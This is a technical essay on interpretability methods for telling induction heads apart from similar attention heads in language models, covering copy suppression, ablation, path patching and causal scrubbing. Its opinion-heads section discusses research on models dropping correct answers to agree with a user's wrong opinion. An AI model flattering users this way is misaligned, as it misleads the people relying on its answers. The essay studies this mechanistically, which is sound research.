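Chen and colleagues investigated why models abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one, and whether the heads responsible are ordinary induction heads. They ran each model on 30 sequences, each with a start token, 50 random tokens and then the same 50 tokens again. They counted a head as an induction head if it scored above the 95th percentile for both prefix matching and copying.

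| Model | Heads | Heads above each cut-off | Expected above both by chance | Actually above both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,024 | about 51 | 2.6 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 1,024 | about 51 | 2.6 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 672 | about 34 | 1.7 | 5 |

Each cut-off is set so that about 5% of heads pass. If the two scores were unrelated, two to three heads in Llama would pass both. Seven do, which is more than chance would usually give (the probability is between 1 and 2% if heads are independent). But about 44 of the 51 strongest prefix-matchers are not among the strongest copiers.

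This seems to conflict with the finding by Olsson and colleagues that heads with high prefix-matching scores also tend to copy. Part of the difference probably comes from how Chen and colleagues measured copying. At each position in the second copy, they took the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token and expressed it as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average effect on 512 random tokens that do not appear in the sequence. Their measure improves on the 2022 copying test in one respect, because the repeated sequence gives an induction head something to match.

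However, the overlap could be small even if every strong prefix-matcher copied. The copying score covers only direct effects, so a head whose output needs further processing by later layers can score close to zero. The score also doesn't measure where the head attends. A late head could score highly by attending only to its own position and strengthening the prediction that earlier induction heads left there. The cut-off admits a fixed number of heads, so each such head takes a place that an induction head might have had.

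A head that copies without matching can also score above zero, because the comparison tokens are all absent from the sequence. Suppose a head has 128 dimensions and each token has a random direction in that space. If the head copies evenly from all 50 tokens, its z-score for the correct token is about 1.6, compared with about 11 for a head that attends only to that token.

The number of heads found also depends on the percentile cut-offs. To qualify as copying under the 2022 definition, a head only has to raise the logit of the token it attends to, so it need not be in the top 5% for copying. The prefix-matching cut-off is probably lenient. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, about 30 heads score 0.3 or more, so some 20 of the top 51 may match prefixes fairly weakly. Seven is therefore not an estimate of how many heads meet the 2022 definition, and most of the other 44 could still be copying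 to some extent.

### Heads that find the token and suppress it

Some heads do the opposite of copying. Olsson and colleagues report that their models with more than 16 layers contain a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. They call these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and do not explain them.

A negative score isn't enough to show suppression because, on the reading of the formula given earlier, a head that raises all the sampled tokens equally also gets a negative score. The test also replaces negative effects with zero, which removes the difference between suppressing a token and ignoring it. Showing suppression would require checking the signed change in the attended token's logit.

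The best-understood suppressor is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. *Copy Suppression* describes how it works. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the token's logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

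On repeated random tokens, the same mechanism has the opposite effect to induction. In p q r s p, induction heads in earlier layers have already predicted q at the second p. The suppressor attends to the earlier q, as an induction head would, but lowers q's logit. In GPT-2 Small, this head ranks first for both suppression on sentences about people and negative induction on repeated random tokens. A list of induction heads based only on prefix matching could therefore include a head that lowers the logits induction heads raise.

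The suppressor doesn't need to match the preceding token. In the "love" example, "and" has not occurred before, so there is no prefix to match. Its query reads the token that the model currently predicts, and its key reads the attended token itself. The matching matrix is therefore

$$W_U\,W_{QK}\,\widetilde W_E ,$$

with a row for each predicted token and a column for each attended token. *Copy Suppression* finds that the diagonal entry is the largest in its row for 95.72% of the vocabulary. GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding tokens, so a head that simply matched similar tokens might produce this pattern too. But when the researchers put embeddings processed by the first MLP on the query side as well, the diagonal stood out much less. The previous-token trace examines a different term on both sides, so it should be close to zero for this head.

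The OV circuit is easier to recognise. For 84.70% of tokens, the head's effect on the token's own logit is among the ten most negative in its column of the OV table, and for 98.86% it is in the bottom 5%. A diagonal this consistently low should make eigenvalue positivity negative, at least after subtracting the column means. On real text, in 78.24% of cases where the head attends strongly to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most.

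It isn't clear whether the large-model heads that Olsson and colleagues noticed work this way. *Copy Suppression* finds similar heads in GPT-2 Medium and weaker examples in Pythia models, and reports that suppression on sentences correlates strongly with negative induction across several models. That correlation covers only heads that score positive on both measures, and the researchers say they have no mechanistic account for the other models. A head that matched the preceding token and then suppressed what followed would score the same on both measures. The previous-token trace could distinguish the two mechanisms, because it should be high for such a head and close to zero for a suppressor like the one in GPT-2 Small.

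### Heads whose output only later layers use

A head can also match correctly but have almost no direct effect on the token it finds, because it writes information for later layers. The translation head with a copying score of 0.20 may partly fit this description. The heads that Chen and colleagues set out to study may be another example.

These "opinion heads" carry a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt. In Llama they are in layer 16 or earlier (counting from 0), while the answer becomes readable at that position only from layer 17. Chen and colleagues found that no opinion head in any of the three models exceeded the copying cut-off. But five of Mistral's 20 opinion heads exceeded the prefix-matching cut-off, compared with one expected by chance, and three of Gemma's 20 did. The excess could be due to where opinion heads are located, if induction heads are common in the same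 layers.

Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads are not induction heads. The low copying scores only weakly support this. These scores measure direct effects on the logits, so they would probably miss the opinion signal, which Chen and colleagues describe as one that the unembedding cannot yet decode. Their experiment with paraphrased opinions is more convincing. In it, the user describes the answer instead of naming it, for example "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten most influential heads in Llama stay the same, even though the opinion and the answer share no words. These heads must do more than copy tokens, although some may also match exact repeats.

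To find out what the opinion heads write, Chen and colleagues moved head outputs from one trivia question to an unrelated one. In Llama, moving an opinion head's output raised the probability of the first question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as moving an answer-retrieving head's output did. This suggests that an opinion head mostly writes a reference to something in its own prompt, and later layers use that reference to look it up.

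The OV table ends at the unembedding, so it can't detect whether a later head uses the output. One could replace $W_U$ with a later head's query, key or value weights, but this requires knowing which later head uses the output. A copying score near zero therefore doesn't show that a head's match is useless to the model.

### Heads that choose among several matches

Some heads complete the pattern from only some of the earlier occurrences. Saanum and Schulz studied this in a group of induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They gave the model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at how each head divided its attention among the repetitions:

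- Head 1 favoured the most recent one.
- Head 4 attended about equally to all of them.
- Head 6 favoured the first.
- Head 7 also spread its attention over all of them, but included the tokens around each match.

With two copies of a random sequence, heads 1, 4 and 6 would look alike. With four copies, their scores depend on which targets count. If only the most recent successor counts, an ideal version of head 1 scores 1, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier successors scores $(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13)/3\approx0.61$, and a head that always attends to the successor in the first copy scores 0.33. If all earlier successors count, all three score 1.

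Saanum and Schulz then scrambled the words in the third repetition, so the words following each token there no longer predicted what came next. Heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to that repetition. A head that matched only the current token would still have attended to it.

In a third experiment, Saanum and Schulz made three scrambled versions of the phrase, A, B and C, and presented each three times in random order, such as A B A C B C A B C. All three versions contain the same tokens, so the current token alone doesn't identify the right successor. Most of the heads attended more to successors from the matching version. Head 7 spread its attention across versions during the first three blocks and then concentrated it on the matching one. Saanum and Schulz suggest that this head adapts to the text, perhaps through something like a prediction error.

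A fixed match on two or three preceding tokens could explain much of this, because those tokens usually reveal which version the model is reading. The delay doesn't necessarily rule this out, because if the first three blocks are A, B and C, the third has no earlier match and a fixed matcher would favor neither A nor B. If the third block is another A, a fixed matcher should already favor the first A, so a delay there would be better evidence of adaptation.

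*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar adaptive heads in several models, including when the input is natural language. These heads tend to be in later layers than induction heads that do not adapt. Some heads that are not induction heads also learn to attend to the right context.

A head may also need a longer match before it acts. GPT-2 Small has two well-known induction heads in layer 5. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares them by inspecting the ten features that each head contributes to most, according to its weights. Head 1 specialises in repeats where at least two preceding tokens match, as in A B C ... A B, while head 5 mostly handles shorter matches. Both can score well on a fully repeated sequence. In random text with isolated repeats of a single token, head 5 should still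 attend to the token after the earlier copy, but head 1 mostly should not.

### Heads with several jobs

A head may do something entirely different on inputs that don't call for induction. One of the clearest examples of a head with several jobs is not an induction head. Luger and colleagues found an early-layer head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had studied for its role in tracking the width of a line of text. It does three things:

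- From a newline, it attends to a previous newline, which helps the model work out how long the current line is.
- In a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776", it attends from "776" to "1".
- In a long word such as "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

These three behaviours could be one if the head represented all three cases alike. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest output, then plotted each set along the few directions in which it varies most (principal component analysis). The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots. The researchers treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, since directions with high variance need not affect the attention score. A stronger test, which they have not done, would be to build three heads that each do one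 job and show that together they reproduce the original.

A head can write the results of different tasks in different directions, whereas a single neuron can write in only one. Later layers can therefore tell the results apart.

However, a head can do the same job in examples that look different. The head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions also helps with sentiment labels and dialogue. Its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud, and Luger and colleagues' best guess is that its one general job is to identify the content the model is about to repeat.

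Head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small is closer to induction. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* links it to completing web addresses and to copying digits, such as the final "8" in "Image 5/8" when "Image 2/8" appears earlier. On artificial examples of each task, removing this head raised the loss much more than removing other heads in its layer. Both tasks reuse earlier text, so they may be more related than they look.

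### Why one score hides several jobs

A behavioural score is an average over whatever the test input happens to contain. If a share $\pi_k$ of the scored positions call for job $k$, and the head's average attention to the induction target at those positions is $s_k$, then the overall score is

$$\sum_k \pi_k s_k .$$

Suppose a head completes repeats only when the current token is a number. It puts 0.9 of its attention on the target for numbers and 0.01 for other tokens. If 5% of the sampled tokens are numbers, its score is $0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.01$, or about 0.05. A head that puts 0.05 of its attention on the target at every position gets about the same score, though it never completes a repeat reliably. Plotting the attention for individual tokens would distinguish the two heads.

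The opposite error is also possible, because a head that mostly does something else in ordinary text might do induction at every scored position on random tokens. The test would miss much of what the line-width head does, for example, because random tokens contain few years, ordinary long words or newlines. Even the head's behaviour on repeated newlines would not count as induction, because it attends to the earlier newline and not to the token after it.

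The weight statistics are also averages, but over tokens and directions instead of positions. Suppose a head uses 16 of its 64 dimensions for copying, with eigenvalues of 2, and the other 48 for unrelated work, with eigenvalues split equally between 2 and −2. Its eigenvalue positivity is $32/128=0.25$, although the copying part alone would score 1. A head that copied half the vocabulary and suppressed the other half equally strongly could have a positivity of 0, like a random matrix.

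The trace is a sum over tokens, so a tester can split it into sums for numbers, names, punctuation and so on. This can reveal a function that applies to one group of tokens, but only if the tester has chosen the right groups. Splitting the trace won't separate functions that involve the same tokens in different contexts.

### The four combinations

The table shows what to expect from a head that consistently matches or copies exact tokens. The weight test uses the previous-token trace and OV eigenvalue positivity, and the behavioural test uses the prefix-matching and copying scores. A head that completes the pattern only on some inputs can fit different rows depending on the input, and its average scores may fit none of them.

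| Matches? | Copies? | Example | Weight test | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | standard induction head | high trace, positivity near 1 | both scores high |
| yes | no | suppressor in GPT-2 Small, or a head that writes only for later layers | suppressor: trace near zero, negative positivity; writer for later layers: high trace if it uses a previous-token head, unpredictable positivity | high prefix matching; the attended token's logit falls (suppressor) or hardly changes (writer for later layers) |
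| no | yes | most heads in a one-layer model | trace near zero, or undefined in the first layer; positivity near 1 | prefix matching near chance, copying often high |
| no | no | previous-token head | trace near zero or undefined, positivity usually not high | both scores near chance |

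## Using interventions to decide a disputed head

When a head's weights and behaviour point in different directions, researchers can change part of the model's computation and see how the head's attention or the model's predictions respond. Each kind of change answers a different question:

| Intervention | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the head's output | Does the model need this head for the task? |
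| Remove earlier previous-token heads | Does the head depend on them, by any route? |
| Replace only what those heads contribute to its keys | Does it use K-composition? |
| Replace only what a duplicate-token head contributes to its query | Does it use pointer arithmetic? |
| Replace its attention with an idealised pattern | How much of its usefulness does that pattern explain? |

### Removing the head

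Ablation replaces a head's output with something uninformative, such as zeros, the head's average output on other text, or its output on a randomly chosen input.

Crosbie and Shutova used averages. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B, and compared this with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. The models saw labelled examples and then had to label a new one. In the repetition task, a sequence with a repeated pattern, such as "X H X H", gets the label "Foo" and a sequence without one gets "Bar", so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the four-way task, the label depends on the categories of two words, such as a fruit and an animal, and guessing gives 25%.

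| Accuracy (%) | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% | Top 3% removed | Random 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

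Removing random heads is a necessary control, because removing a random 3% lowers Llama's score on repetition by 11.6 points, compared with 39.8 points for the top 3%. On ordinary classification tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples help compared with none. Removing Llama's top 1% of heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task about subjective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. A hate-speech dataset was the only exception to this pattern in Llama.

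They also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. With the top 1% of Llama's heads, this lowered repetition accuracy to 65.3%, close to the 59.7% after full removal. Much of these heads' usefulness therefore seems to come from induction-like attention. In InternLM2, blocking often did more damage than removal. With the top 3% of heads, repetition accuracy was 61.2% after blocking and 72.5% after removal. One possible reason is that the softmax moves the blocked attention to other tokens, so the head writes misleading information instead of a harmless average. Blocking the same number of other positions would be a useful control.

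These are results for groups of heads, so they can't settle a dispute about a single head. They also don't show how the heads find their targets. Removing heads that use K-composition could produce the same drop as removing heads that use pointer arithmetic.

### Removing the previous-token heads

If a head relies on records of the preceding token, removing the heads that write those records should disrupt its attention. Testing this requires an ablation that lets later heads recompute their attention patterns. Olsson and colleagues mainly report a pattern-preserving ablation, which removes a head's contribution to what later heads write but leaves the later heads' attention patterns unchanged. K-composition works by changing those patterns, so this ablation would miss its effect.

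In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) ran such a test on three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Each of the 2,000 test sequences contained a random pair A B among filler tokens and ended with A. The model had to give B the highest probability. Xu set the outputs of 8 or 9 previous-token heads to zero.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random heads removed |
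|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

The intact models get only 81, 20 and 96 of the 2,000 sequences right, so OLMo's fall to zero is a loss of 20 correct answers. Random guessing would score about 0.01% at best, so the models are doing some induction, but they fail on at least 95% of the sequences. Accuracy also misses the effect of a head that makes B far more likely but not the top prediction. The average log-probability of B would be more informative.

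The controls are weaker than they look. In OLMoE, removing random heads produces more than three quarters of the drop. The control figures are also identical to those Xu gives for a separate experiment that removed three or four induction heads from each model. A matched control for 8 or 9 heads should use a different number of heads and different layers from that one, so the previous-token experiment may not have had its own control. In another experiment on Pythia 1B, nine random draws of heads gave accuracies from 0.65% to 36.05%, so a single draw is unreliable.

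Some of the removed heads could not have supplied the records in question. OLMo's strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, but two of the three induction heads Xu identifies in that model are in layers 2 and 4. In OLMo and OLMoE, the removed group also includes some of the induction heads. The cleanest result is for Pythia, where none of the removed heads are induction heads. It fits K-composition, but previous-token heads probably have many other uses, so removing eight of them could damage induction indirectly. A more direct test would remove only heads in layers before the induction head and measure the induction head's own attention.

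### Replacing one input to the keys or the query

Path patching is more precise because it changes one route through the model and leaves the others alone. The version in *Interpretability in the Wild* takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original text and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a second text and save the output of the earlier head, called the sender.
3. Run it on the original text again with the sender's output from the second text and every other head's output held fixed. Save the resulting input to the disputed head's keys.
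4. Run it on the original text once more, replacing only that input.

The other heads stay fixed in step 3, so a route through a third head doesn't count. The MLPs still respond to the change, so a route through an MLP counts unless the researcher holds the MLPs fixed too.

The toy model from the section on matching weights shows what to look for. In C A B D C A, the induction head attends from the final A to B, because the record at position 3 is "A". In a second text, C B A D C A, the record at position 3 is "B" and the one at position 4 is "A". Write $o_j$ for what the previous-token head adds at position $j$ in the original text and $\tilde o_j$ for what it adds in the second. Leaving aside normalisation, the new key is

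$$k_j'=W_K\,(x_j-o_j+\tilde o_j).$$

If the researcher replaces the keys at positions 3 and 4 in this way, D's key carries the record "A". With a match strength of 5, attention to B falls from 0.97 to 0.01 and attention to D rises to 0.97. Moving attention to a chosen position is stronger evidence than weakening it, which almost any damage could do.

The query-side test for pointer arithmetic is similar. In the original text, "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", "was", "Mr", "D", the earlier "D" is at position 2 and the target is position 3. In a second text, "Mr", "urs", "ley", "D", "was", "Mr", "D", the earlier "D" is at position 4. The researcher takes the duplicate-token head's output at position 7 of the second text and inserts it into the disputed head's query on the original text. A pointer head should now attend to position 5. A head that uses K-composition should still attend to position 3,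 because its keys and the current token haven't changed.

The key-side test is harder to run on many recent models because several heads share one set of keys. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of a model that processes images and text, recomputes only the chosen head's attention scores with the replacement keys, so the other heads still use the original keys. It also patches values while keeping the attention weights fixed. For an induction head, a researcher could replace the value at B with the value of another token and check whether the model's prediction shifts to that token. Unlike the OV table, this test can detect copying that later layers complete.

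### How much does the simple mechanism explain?

In the replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Scherlis also tested idealised attention for the previous-token head. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss from ablating that head, so the head's departures from the rule hardly matter. For the induction head, idealised attention recovered only about 65% with single-token matches and another 10% with two-token matches.

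The remaining quarter means that the head's real attention contains useful information that the idealised pattern lacks. Some of it may come from fuzzy matches, choices among several earlier matches, or a different job. Some may reflect a poor guess about how to divide attention between the first token and the matches. Because loss is not proportional to attention, this does not mean that a quarter of the head's attention goes to something else. The test also can't identify the mechanism, since K-composition and pointer arithmetic can produce the same idealised pattern.

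Redwood's later post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, also tests the mechanism. Causal scrubbing runs every part of the computation that a hypothesis treats as unimportant on an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss should barely change. The researchers studied two induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model, on tokens after which induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when both heads ran on unrelated text, a difference of 0.053 to explain.

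Under the simple hypothesis, queries come from the current token's embedding, keys from the previous-token head, and values from the attended token's embedding. The researchers then extended this hypothesis in stages. The table shows the percentage of the 0.053 that each version recovered.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mechanism | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
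| Add what all first-layer heads typically contribute at those positions | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Treat three first-layer heads as attending only to the current token, for queries | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Allow for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The 79% for keys is good support for K-composition in this model, although other first-layer heads also help. The simple mechanism does worst on queries. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token or to other copies of it. This changes the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads read the changed version. The standard previous-token trace leaves out this contribution, which could explain a disputed head's low trace without pointer arithmetic.

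In every row, the joint figure is within 1.5 points of the product of the other three. For the simple mechanism, for example, the product is $0.51\times0.79\times0.90\approx0.36$. Errors in the queries, keys and values seem to compound, so three results that are each respectable can together give a poor explanation of the head.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) tests similar hypotheses on what appears to be the same model. It averages the absolute change in loss over all tokens, so decreases on some tokens can't cancel out increases on others. By this stricter measure, the simple mechanism explains 48.7% for queries, 53.3% for keys, 64.1% for values and only 28.2% for all three together.

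Adding other first-layer heads and longer matches raises the joint figure to 55.2%. Much of the rest comes from one of the two heads also "parroting", meaning that it attends to earlier tokens of a kind that often recurs, whatever came before them. Letting the keys include the attended token itself raises the total to 73.5%. This head is an induction head, but a good deal of what it does is not induction.

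### What an ablation can hide

A head can matter even if removing it changes little, because other parts of the model may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this compensation after removing whole attention layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Rushing and Nanda found it after removing individual heads in several model families in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). The compensation is usually incomplete, varies a lot between prompts, and sometimes overshoots the original effect.

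*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Three heads normally help the model choose the right name in a sentence. Removing all three only lowers the right name's logit advantage from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads raise their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Examining the intact model wouldn't reveal these backups, because they do little until the main heads are removed.

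Gong and colleagues find backup heads by measuring which heads have a larger ablation effect after the main heads are removed than in the intact model. They also tried this method on induction heads in eight other models. The heads they selected completed the circuit better than random heads in all eight, but better than the next induction heads on each model's list in only five. It therefore makes sense to retest a disputed induction head after removing the other strong induction heads.

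Ablation can also cause damage unrelated to the head's normal function. Later layers may never have received zeros from that head in training, so they may respond unusually. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the choice of replacement matters, using prompts in which GPT-2 small has to continue a number range. The model gives a number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the input to head 6 in layer 5 with noise lowers this to 82.5%, but replacing that input with one from a prompt containing a different number leaves it at 88.0%. The head may help the model recognise that a number is present without conveying which number it is. A replacement from a similar text keeps everything the two texts share, so it tests only the effect of what differs between them.

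If several heads do the same job and a majority of them is enough, a hypothesis that includes only that majority can recover all of the loss. Causal scrubbing and path patching can therefore show that a set of routes is sufficient on the tested text, but not that it is complete.

### Deciding one hypothetical head

Suppose a head has a prefix-matching score of 0.8, a previous-token trace near zero and weak copying in its OV table. The score holds at several sequence lengths and, if the model has rotary embeddings, the trace uses the right distance. We can conclude only that the head attends to the induction target on repeated random tokens.

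The tests below first check whether the head matters and what it passes on, then how it finds its target. The effect of each removal needs to be compared with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers, over several draws. Each removal should be done both by replacing the head's output with its average and by replacing it with a resampled output.

| Test | Result | What it means | Wording it justifies |
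|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the head and measure the loss on the second copy | Loss rises more than in the controls | The model uses the head here | "helps the model continue repeated random tokens" |
| | Loss falls | The head works against copying | "opposes copying on repeated random tokens" |
| | No change, even after removing other strong induction heads | The model does not need the head here | "attends to the induction target, with no measured effect on prediction" |
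| 2. Replace the value at the target with another token's value | Prediction moves towards that token | The head passes on the token's identity, perhaps for later layers to use | "promotes the token it attends to" |
| | Prediction moves away from it | The head suppresses what it finds | "finds the induction target and suppresses it" |
| | No change | The head may write something else | "matches prefixes, with no evidence of copying" |
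| 3. Remove earlier previous-token heads and measure this head's attention | Attention to the target collapses | It depends on them by some route | "depends on previous-token heads" |
| | Attention stays | Other heads supply the record, or the mechanism is different | "does not depend on the previous-token heads tested" |
| 4. Swap the previous-token records in its keys | Attention follows the record | The keys use that record | "uses K-composition with these previous-token heads" |
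| 5. Move the position supplied to its query | Attention moves to one place after the new position | The query uses a pointer | "uses pointer arithmetic" |
| 6. Compare the results of tests 4 and 5 | Attention follows neither change | The proposed routes do not explain the match | "matches prefixes by an unknown mechanism" |

The first two tests can settle whether the head behaves as an induction head. Olsson and colleagues also define an induction head as any head that makes B more likely on repeated random tokens, so the head can act with help from later layers. If the head passes both tests with a positive effect, weak copying in the OV table is no reason to reject it.

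Test 4 could succeed despite the near-zero trace. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that removing the previous-token heads lowers the head's attention to its target from 0.80 to 0.10. Swapping the records barely changes the head's attention when the MLPs are held fixed, but moves 0.70 of the attention to the new position when the MLPs can respond. The head then uses K-composition through an MLP, which the trace can't detect. If it also passes the first two tests, one could write: "On repeated random tokens, this is an induction head that finds its target using records that previous-token heads write and an MLP then transforms."

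If removing the previous-token heads instead left the head's attention at 0.78, and the query-side change moved that attention to the predicted position, the description "an induction head that uses pointer arithmetic" would be justified for the same inputs. If neither swap worked, the right description would be "an induction head by behaviour, mechanism unknown". It would be worth first replacing the current token with a new one to check whether the head matches only on earlier tokens.
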